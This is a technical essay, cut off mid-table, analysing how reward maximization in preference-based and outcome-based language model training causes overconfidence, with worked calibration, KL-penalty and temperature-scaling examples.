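# Does reward maximization itself make language models overconfident? Mode-seeking as a shared cause of calibration loss in preference-based and outcome-based training

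## What calibration is, and the two kinds of reward training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Language models are often well calibrated after pretraining alone, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, but they are often overconfident after reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is reward maximization itself or the particular rewards that developers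 use.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, at each level of confidence, the share of its answers that are right equals that confidence. In the standard example, given in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gets half its answers right is perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%, and badly overconfident if its confidence is always 90%.

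The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.90, and 45 of those answers (75%) are right, a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.60, and 20 answers (50%) are right, a gap of 0.10. Then:

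ECE = (60/100 × 0.15) + (40/100 × 0.10) = 0.13

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that ECE depends on how one draws the groups. It also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that during reinforcement learning, ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. A model that is 98% confident in everything has an ECE of 0.48 when half its answers are right and 0.28 when 70% are, although its confidence is as uninformative as before. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a version that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

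AUROC measures a different property, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones in the example make 2,275 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 900 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 300, and the two tie in 1,075. AUROC is therefore (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63.

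In the next table, the 100 answers are the same and only the confidence in them changes. The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

| Confidence on the 60 answers / on the 40 answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.230 |
| 0.65 / 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
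| 0.75 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.213 |

In the middle row, the model gives every answer a confidence of 65%, its overall accuracy. Its ECE is therefore perfect, but its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns about this case and so reports AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score is better for the bottom row because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that giving the true probability achieves the best expected score.

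The opposite failure, poor calibration with good separation of right from wrong answers, also occurs. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 but whose AUROC is 1. In practice, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a milder form, with high ECE and strong separation, in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families. The distinction matters for reward training because it affects whether the harm can be reversed. Raising every confidence by the same amount worsens ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged, and a simple rescaling can correct it. But if training pushes right and wrong answers alike to near-certainty, it may erase the information that distinguished them, which rescaling cannot restore.

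Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Three kinds of confidence

All of these measures require a confidence as input, and there are at least three ways to get one from a language model. Suppose a model has just answered the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

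Answer probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token in an answer. It can be low, say 0.30, even for a fact the model mostly gets right, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Researchers often avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

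Sample agreement measures confidence by how often a model's responses agree in meaning, whatever their wording. For example, a researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with the randomness of normal generation left on, and groups the responses by meaning. If seven mean Canberra, two Sydney and one Melbourne, the confidence in Canberra is 0.70. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, with a second language model that first reduces each response to a short answer.

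Stated confidence is whatever the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Here it might write "95% sure".

So the same model, on the same question, has a confidence of 0.30, 0.70 or 0.95, depending on the signal used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. When confidence is measured also matters, at least for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Finlay and colleagues distinguish the confidence a model states before reasoning, which estimates its chance of solving the problem, from the confidence it states afterwards, which concerns the particular answer it has reached.

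Training can also change one kind of confidence while leaving the others mostly unchanged. Ma and colleagues do this deliberately. Their model writes its reasoning and answer, then a confidence figure. One reward applies to the reasoning and answer tokens and another to the confidence tokens, with a mask keeping them separate. Both rewards still update the same weights, so the separation cannot be complete, but the design lets developers train stated confidence largely on its own. A theory about how training redistributes probability among responses therefore applies directly to answer probability and sample agreement, but applies to stated confidence only through a further step, because "95% sure" is itself a string of tokens that training can make more or less likely.

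### Training on preferences

Preference-based training starts from comparisons. A person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to turn such choices into a reward. A second network, the reward model, gives each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons converts the scores into a probability of preference:

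P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means A should win 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points means 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score does not change these percentages. Developers fit the reward model by making the choices people made as probable as possible.

The language model then trains against these scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the quantity to maximize is

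expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy of it from before reward training. KL is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty weight β sets the restraint: with a large β the model stays close to the reference, and with a small β it is freer to pursue reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a language model that drifts too far in search of high scores can end up producing nonsense that happens to score well.

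Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For a given reward and β, exactly one distribution over responses maximizes the objective (the target distribution), and its formula can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Up to a constant that cancels in comparisons, the reward of a response is β × log(π / π_ref), where π / π_ref is how many times more likely the response is under the language model than under the reference model. DPO uses this expression in place of the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Developers usually run DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF generates fresh responses during training.

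### Training on outcomes

Outcome-based training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a check. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, the check is usually a set of tests that the model's code must pass.

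A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores them all, and computes for each response an advantage, which says how far and in which direction to change the probability of that response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that six of eight responses are right. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the six more likely and the two less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when nearly all the responses are right, or nearly all wrong, because the standard deviation is then small.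 With seven right out of eight, the single wrong response gets −2.65. Some later variants leave out this division.

Standard GRPO keeps the KL penalty. According to Lambert, however, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because training runs became longer and a verifier is harder to exploit than a reward model.

A 0/1 reward does not depend on the model's confidence. A right answer earns 1 whether the model reaches it in every sample or by luck in one sample out of eight. A wrong answer earns 0, however hesitant or certain the surrounding text is.

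### Two directions of KL

The KL penalty has a direction, and some explanations of overconfidence rest on it. For two distributions A and B over the same responses,

KL(A ‖ B) = sum over all responses of A × log(A / B)

The value is zero when A and B are identical and positive otherwise. The order of A and B matters because each term is weighted by A. Reverse KL puts the model being trained first, so it averages over that model's outputs. Forward KL puts the other distribution first and averages over its outputs. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL.

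A two-peaked distribution shows the difference. Let there be three possible responses, left, middle and right, and let the distribution to match give them 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. Now suppose that the model is too simple to form two peaks. It can put 0.98 on one end and 0.01 on each of the other two responses, or it can put one third on each. With natural logarithms, the distances are:

| Fit | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
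|---|---|---|
| One peak (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Flat (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Minimizing reverse KL selects the single peak, and minimizing forward KL selects the flat fit. The single peak gives almost no probability to the right-hand response. This omission adds 1.93 to forward KL, where its weight is 0.495, but barely changes reverse KL, where its weight is 0.01. The flat fit puts a third of its probability on a middle response that should almost never occur, which adds 1.17 to reverse KL and barely changes forward KL. *TMPO* (2026) notes that as the model's probability for a possible response goes to zero, the forward penalty grows without bound, while the reverse contribution vanishes. For this reason, reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering.

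The result depends on restricting the model to one peak. A model that could form two peaks would match the distribution exactly, making both distances zero. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) takes the contrast from Kevin Murphy's 2023 textbook and acknowledges that it may be weaker for highly expressive models. Lambert observes that the intuition assumes a model with one peak, while pretrained language models have many. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute that the intuition carries over to reinforcement learning in any simple way.

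### Three candidate answers

RLHF and outcome-based training both maximize an expected reward, with or without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and DPO aims at the same objective more directly. That objective is therefore a plausible shared cause of overconfidence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty counteracts this but needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues also blame the objective, but they count the penalty weight and the reference model as part of the problem. Ma and colleagues call overconfidence a "structural consequence" of rewarding whole responses for correctness, a claim they make only for outcome-based training. If the objective is the shared cause, a reward model and a verifier should damage calibration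 in much the same way, and a suitable change to the objective should help with both.

Another possibility is that each kind of reward has its own fault. Preference data can give too much weight to a confident tone and too little to accuracy or appropriate doubt, as Lambert notes, and a reward model fitted to such data will reward confidence directly. A verifier doesn't score tone, but it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report the same complaint about benchmark scoring. If this explanation is right, better preference data would fix overconfidence after RLHF but would not help a model trained on mathematics problems with a verifier.

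The cause may instead lie outside both rewards and the objective they share. It could be a detail of the optimizer, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, usually comes before reward training and could already cause some of the calibration loss. Long reasoning is another possible cause. Nakkiran and colleagues find that step-by-step reasoning breaks the calibration of sample agreement even in models that have had no reward training. But they also find that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning breaks it when the answers are short, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

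These answers are compatible, and each may explain a different kind of confidence. Maximizing expected reward could narrow a model's samples to one answer, while raters' preference for a confident tone could lead it to write "95% sure".

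## Theory: how maximizing reward makes a calibrated model overconfident

Pretraining ties a model's confidence to its accuracy by minimizing log loss, the average of −log(probability) over the text that actually occurs. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues show in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) that this is the same as minimizing the forward KL from the training text to the model. Reward training replaces log loss with expected reward, which does not tie confidence to accuracy.

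### Why log loss produces calibration

Suppose that a pretrained model has a sample agreement of 70% on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Nakkiran and colleagues use this case to show that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss. Whenever its confidence is 70%, the model could multiply the probability of every wording of its favorite answer by 9/14 and then rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. Its confidence would fall to 60%. If each question has only two possible answers, its average log loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673.

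Theorem 7 of their paper generalizes the example. All possible responses are sorted into classes, for instance by meaning, and the model's confidence is the total probability of the most probable class. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every response in that class by a factor between 1/e and e that may depend only on the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such adjustment lowers its expected log loss on them.

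A short calculation shows why. Take all the questions on which confidence is c, let a be the share the model gets right, and multiply the top class by e^t. The expected loss changes by

log(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a, so an overconfident model can reduce its loss with a small negative t, and an underconfident one with a small positive t. When c = a, the slope is zero, and because the expression is convex, no value of t reduces the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a more general version for any proper scoring rule, so the result does not depend on the logarithm.

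The theorem does not show that pretraining reaches this state. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a pretrained model has already made every improvement that is easy for it to learn, which earlier theory only partly supports. The adjustment is also easy to learn only if the model can tell, before writing its first token, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a long calculation. Finally, the relevant loss is on the questions used to measure calibration, not the training data. Image classifiers trained with log loss are sometimes badly overconfident, and Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to training that continues after the loss on held-out data has started to rise.

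The theory gives "no reason to expect calibration" in models trained with RLHF, DPO or verifiable rewards, but it doesn't rule calibration out. Showing that reward maximization harms calibration requires a separate argument.

### Why expected reward does not

The expected reward of a model π is a weighted sum,

expected reward = sum over all responses y of π(y) × r(y)

in which every probability appears multiplied by a constant. The expression is linear in the probabilities, and a linear expression has no preferred value in the interior of its range. It keeps improving as probability moves from a lower-reward response to a higher-reward one, until there is none left to move.

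Suppose a model cannot tell apart a set of questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. A is correct on 70% of the questions and B on the other 30%. A verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The model must answer A with the same probability q on every question, so its expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

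| Probability of A | Expected log loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.540 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.580 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 | 0.620 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.700 |

Log loss is lowest at q = 0.70, the true frequency, but reward keeps rising up to q = 1.00. Sampled answers do become more accurate, from 58% right at q = 0.70 to 70% at q = 1.00. But in every row, A is the model's most probable answer and is right 70% of the time, so any q above 0.70 is overconfident.

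Two recent papers on small decision models discuss 1/0 rewards. *SanSi* (2026) says that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability", and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that one should expect the resulting model to be overconfident. Both describe a remedy in which the reward for an answer is its correctness minus the probability the model gave it. In the example, the average reward is then 0.7 − q for A and 0.3 − (1 − q) for B. At q = 0.70 both are zero, so the average update is zero. At q = 0.80 the average reward is −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B, which pushes the model back toward 0.70. The average update under this reward follows the gradient of half the Brier score, a proper scoring rule.

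The same reasoning applies to preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A reward model that captures this split exactly will score the first response slightly higher, and a model that maximizes the score with no penalty will give the first response every time. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for verifiable rewards, but they wrongly claim that every optimum puts all its probability on one response. When several responses tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is equally good.

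### The distribution that the penalty selects

Standard RLHF and standard GRPO do have a penalty, and with it the optimum is no longer at the extreme. One can find it by rewriting the objective. Start from

J(π) = sum of π(y) × r(y) − β × sum of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The reward r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y)/β)), so the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β × sum of π(y) × log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] )

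The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1. Let Z be their total, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, so J increases only when the reverse KL to π* decreases. This KL is zero when π equals π*, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalized. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the identity also holds when the model can represent only some distributions, so maximizing the penalized reward over any family of models means finding the member closest to π* in reverse KL.

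In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and Perez interpret the reference model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the target as the updated belief. They say that maximizing reward alone, by contrast, "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse".

The formula is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's:

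log-odds of A in the target = log-odds of A in the reference + (r_A − r_B)/β

Each unit of reward difference adds 1/β to the log-odds, so a small β turns a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability.

### One example under both kinds of reward

Suppose the reference model is perfectly calibrated on the questions above and gives A 70% and B 30%, a log-odds of ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

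With a verifier, the difference in average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At β = 1, the log-odds rise to 1.25 and A's probability rises to 77.7%. At β = 0.1, the log-odds rise to 4.85 and A's probability rises to 99.2%.

For preference-based training, suppose the raters always pick the right answer. They then prefer A in 70% of comparisons on these questions. If the reward model cannot tell the questions apart either, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to that share gives A a reward advantage of ln(7/3). At β = 1, this advantage doubles the log-odds of A, which raises its probability to 84.5%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the log-odds by eleven.

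| Training | Difference in reward | Probability of A, β = 1 | Probability of A, β = 0.1 | Accuracy of the favorite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome-based | 0.40 | 77.7% | 99.2% | 70% |
| Preference-based | 0.85 | 84.5% | 99.99% | 70% |

Here, the verifier makes no mistakes, the raters don't prefer confident wording, and the reference model starts out calibrated. The overconfidence therefore comes entirely from the objective, a cause that preference-based and outcome-based training share.

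The Bayesian reading helps explain this overconfidence. Updating a belief on evidence is sound when the evidence is new, but in this example the reward carries the same information that the reference model already has, that A is right 70% of the time. Multiplying odds of 7 to 3 by the same odds gives 49 to 9, which counts the information twice. At β = 0.1 it is counted eleven times, and the odds reach about 11,000 to 1.

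The table does not show that preference-based training is worse, because the same β does not restrain both methods equally. A verifier's scale is fixed at 0 and 1, while the reward model's scale comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. In this example, preference-based training with β = 0.21 would match outcome-based training with β = 0.1. Dymetman makes a related point about verifiers alone. For the target to give right responses 90% of the time, β must be about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

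### Where the two cases come apart

The objective is the same in both cases, but the distortion takes a different form in each. The comparison below is a new, unpublished calculation. It assumes that the reference model is calibrated on every group of questions it can distinguish, and that each question has two possible answers with one wording each. It also assumes that training reaches the target distribution exactly and that the rewards reflect the true frequencies, as they do with a perfect verifier or ideal raters.

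Let p be the chance that A is right, and let it vary from one group of questions to another. After preference-based training, the log-odds of A are

ln(p/(1−p)) + (1/β) × ln(p/(1−p)) = (1 + 1/β) × ln(p/(1−p))

Maximizing reward multiplies the original log-odds by the same factor for every p. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all log-probabilities by a temperature T and renormalizes. Setting T = 1 + 1/β undoes the distortion exactly, on both easy and hard questions. T is 2 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1.

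After outcome-based training, the rewards are p and 1 − p, so the log-odds are

ln(p/(1−p)) + (2p − 1)/β

The added term is not proportional to the original log-odds. It can never exceed 1/β, because a verifier's reward cannot exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry gap grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%. The temperature that would restore p is

T = 1 + (2p − 1) / (β × ln(p/(1−p)))

The correct temperature falls from 1 + 1/(2β) on questions that are nearly a coin toss towards 1 on questions that are nearly certain, so no single temperature works for every question. The next table gives the figures for β = 0.1. Its last column applies the correct temperature for the 70% questions to all the others.

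| Chance that A is right | Confidence after preference-based training | Confidence after outcome-based training | Temperature that corrects the outcome case | Outcome case corrected with T = 5.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98.9% | 91.7% | 5.93 | 60.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 99.2% | 5.72 | 70.0% |
| 90% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | 4.64 | 85.6% |
| 99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | 3.13 | 92.5% |

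A temperature fitted to the uncertain questions makes the model underconfident on the easy ones. So if the shared account is right, a single temperature should correct the calibration of a preference-trained model better than that of an outcome-trained one. Measured temperature corrections can show whether it does.

However, the prediction fails if raters sometimes choose the wrong answer. With a 10% error rate, their preference for A never goes above 90%, so the reward gap has a ceiling, as a verifier's reward does. At β = 0.1, the preference case would then need a temperature of 8.8 on the 70% questions and 5.6 on the 99% questions. The correction would also be inexact if the reference model were already miscalibrated.

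In both cases confidence still rises with p, so the questions keep their order and AUROC does not change. A curve more flexible than a single temperature could therefore recover the original probabilities. But without the penalty (β = 0), every question in the table gets a confidence of exactly 100%, and the difference between a 60% question and a 99% question is lost. Very small values of β have nearly the same effect, because the remaining differences are too small to estimate from samples.

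### Stated confidence

The argument so far covers answer probability and sample agreement, but not stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) classifies a reward for correctness alone as biased toward neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model writes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proves that if a score for the stated confidence is added to the correctness reward, writing the true probability is optimal if and only if that score is a proper scoring rule.

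If a response consists of an answer followed by a confidence figure, and the reward depends only on the answer, then the factor exp(r/β) in the target distribution is the same for every figure that could follow a given answer, so those figures keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. For example, suppose the reference model writes "70% sure" after A and "30% sure" after B. After outcome-based training at β = 0.1, the model answers A 99.2% of the time, still writes "70% sure", and is still right in 70% of those cases. Its stated confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its sample agreement is 29 points too high.

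Shared weights may blur this separation in real training. If developers drop the penalty, the objective no longer keeps stated confidence from changing. If raters like confident answers, a preference reward can also depend directly on the wording. These are additional causes of overconfidence, so an overconfident "95% sure" is not evidence for the mechanism described here.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

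The 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues develops the preference side of the argument furthest. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually ignores what a minority of raters prefer. Their standard of comparison is preference matching, which requires the probability of each response to be

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / sum of exp(r(y')) over all responses y'

For two responses this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a model that matches preferences gives each response as often as raters prefer it. In the example above, it would give A 70% of the time.

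Standard RLHF does not make the model's preferences match the raters', even with a perfect reward model. When β = 1, the trained model's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds times the raters' odds. The trained model's odds match the raters' for every possible reward only if β = 1 and the reference model gives all responses the same probability, which no useful language model does. If the reference model gives one of the two responses almost all the probability, the trained model will too, almost regardless of what the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues checked how often this occurs by generating pairs of responses to the same prompt with Llama-2-7B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were far more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, since every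 extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. Two long texts can therefore differ enormously in probability for reasons unrelated to quality, so this finding is weak evidence about short factual answers.

Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. They prove that the only terms that guarantee a match between the model's preferences and the reward model's are −log π(y), with a weight of exactly 1, plus terms that do not affect the optimum. Used alone, however, the bonus ruined the text. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity (a measure of how improbable the generated text is, token by token) of 2,344, against about 7 with standard RLHF, because the new objective does not keep probability off the vast number of meaningless strings. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the reference model as a filter, applying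 the entropy bonus to responses to which it assigns high probability and the usual penalty to the rest. This reduced the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and by 41% on OPT-1.3B. These figures do not measure calibration, because they compare the model with its reward model rather than with the truth.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) locates the problem inside the KL penalty, which can be split into two parts:

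−β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β × entropy of π + β × average of log π_ref over the model's outputs

The entropy term spreads probability out, and the other term favors outputs that were likely under the reference model. The paper proves that when groups of people disagree, RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude, and it proposes giving the two terms separate weights. In the 70/30 example, if the entropy term has weight α and the other term keeps weight β, the log-odds after preference-based training are (1 + β)/α times the original ones. Setting α = 1 + β therefore restores 70/30 exactly. So in this idealized case, the model can be trained to maximize reward, stay close to the reference model and remain calibrated if the entropy term is large enough.

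Preference matching and calibration are different properties. A model that matches preferences is calibrated only if the share of raters who prefer an answer equals the chance that it is right. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. A later paper, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), extends the argument to factual questions. It argues that collapse generalizes, so a model that has learned to favor one response heavily in preference pairs will also favor one option heavily in a multiple-choice question, whether or not the option is right. This is a hypothesis about how learned behavior transfers between tasks. The formula for the target distribution does not imply it, because the formula covers only the training prompts.

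### When a concentrated model is still calibrated

The 70/30 example assumes that the model cannot tell the questions apart, so its accuracy cannot improve. Without that assumption, a model can concentrate its probability on one answer without becoming overconfident. The 2025 paper by Xiao and colleagues illustrates this with two hypothetical models that both have an ECE of zero. One gives each of four options 25% on every question, and the other puts 100% on a single option and is always right.

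Outcome-based training can move a model towards the second of these. If the model can recognize the kind of question, the right answer has an expected reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. Starting from a reference model that gives the right answer a probability of 70%, the target gives it 86% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1, where its accuracy is also almost 100%.

Most training will fall somewhere between the two cases. Take 100 questions from the example, of which 70 have the answer A and 30 the answer B. Suppose the model learns during training to recognize 20 of the B questions and answers them correctly. On the other 80 it still favors A and is right on 70, so its total accuracy is 90%. At β = 0.1 its confidence is above 99.9% on all 100 questions. The gap between confidence and accuracy is about 10 points, compared with 29 when it had learned nothing. When a model is already nearly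 certain, learning more narrows the gap by raising accuracy, but some gap remains until accuracy is perfect.

This also limits a second theoretical result from Ma and colleagues, which they call a gradient conflict. They show that if a model is overconfident, and its right responses tend to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones, then the update that most improves accuracy points against the update that most improves calibration. This happens because moving probability towards right responses also raises average confidence. But their calibration gradient treats accuracy as fixed, so the proof leaves out the fact that higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. The conflict is real on questions where the model has nothing more to learn. On other questions, calibration gets worse only if confidence rises faster than accuracy.

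The two kinds of reward may differ in whether accuracy rises along with confidence. A verifier rewards only correct answers, so what the model learns about the questions tends to raise both. Rewards based on raters' comparisons also depend on style, length and tone, and a model can become more concentrated by learning those without becoming more accurate.

Ma and colleagues give one reason to expect overconfidence even from a model that has learned all its training questions. A network's outputs change smoothly as its input changes, so extreme confidence on a training question carries over to similar questions. But a small change to a question, such as altering one number in a mathematics problem, can make the old answer wrong. A model that is rightly certain about its training questions may therefore also be certain of wrong answers to new questions that resemble them. They offer this as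 a remark, not a theorem, and it depends on certainty generalizing more widely than knowledge does.

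## Theory: does the reverse-KL penalty cause the concentration?

In the 70/30 example, a perfect verifier and a calibrated reference model still led to 99.2% confidence in an answer that was right 70% of the time. The penalty was a reverse KL, the direction usually called mode-seeking, and some researchers blame this direction for the concentration. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, trace GRPO's loss of diverse solutions to "reverse KL minimization's mode-seeking behavior". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also call the standard penalty mode-seeking and fault the field for neglecting the alternatives. A forward-KL penalty should prevent most of the overconfidence if the direction of the KL causes it, but not if reward maximization does.

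### Why the textbook picture does not carry over

The contrast between mode-seeking and mode-covering arises only when the model is too simple to match the distribution it is fitted to. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible model can reach the target of the penalized objective, whichever direction of KL it minimizes. A model that reaches this target is as concentrated as the target itself, whose shape follows from the log-odds formula. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, a reward lead of 0.1 for one response over another adds 100 to the log-odds, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^100, or more than 10^43.

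With a different reward, the same penalty can produce two peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that is positive for outputs the reference model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. With this reward, the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty is exactly the desired mixture of two bell curves. Such a reward can also repair calibration. Suppose a reference model gives A 90% and B 10%, the true frequencies are 70% and 30%, and β is 0.1. A reward of 0.1 × ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.025 for A and 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.1) = +0.110 for B brings A down to exactly 70%. Setting these rewards requires knowing the true frequencies, but the example shows that a reverse-KL penalty does not necessarily concentrate the model's distribution.

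With ordinary rewards, two peaks of similar height may exist only in a narrow range of β. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 tokens with two high-reward peaks. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but was about 6.7 times less likely in the reference. The formula makes the two equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

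Others have argued that the penalty protects against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, and concludes that it cannot collapse. The proof is correct but guarantees very little, since a response with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice. Lambert uses the mode-seeking picture to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Reverse KL can move one peak towards the reward and leave the others alone. We therefore cannot tell from the mode-seeking picture alone whether a model will lose its other answers.

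### The same example with a forward-KL penalty

The direction can be tested by changing it and keeping everything else the same. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Only part of this KL depends on π, so the quantity to maximize is

sum of π(y) × r(y) + β × sum of π_ref(y) × log π(y)

with the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. The derivative must therefore be the same number, λ, for every response:

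r(y) + β × π_ref(y) / π(y) = λ

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

Here λ is larger than the highest reward, and its exact value is the one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (This form assumes that the reference model gives some probability to a response with the highest reward.)

In the outcome-based example at β = 0.1, A has a reference probability of 0.7 and an average reward of 0.7, and B has 0.3 for both. The condition on λ is

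0.07 / (λ − 0.7) + 0.03 / (λ − 0.3) = 1

The solution is λ ≈ 0.775, which gives A a probability of 93.7%. The next table applies the formula to both kinds of training. A is right 70% of the time in every row.

| Training | β | Confidence in A, reverse KL | Confidence in A, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
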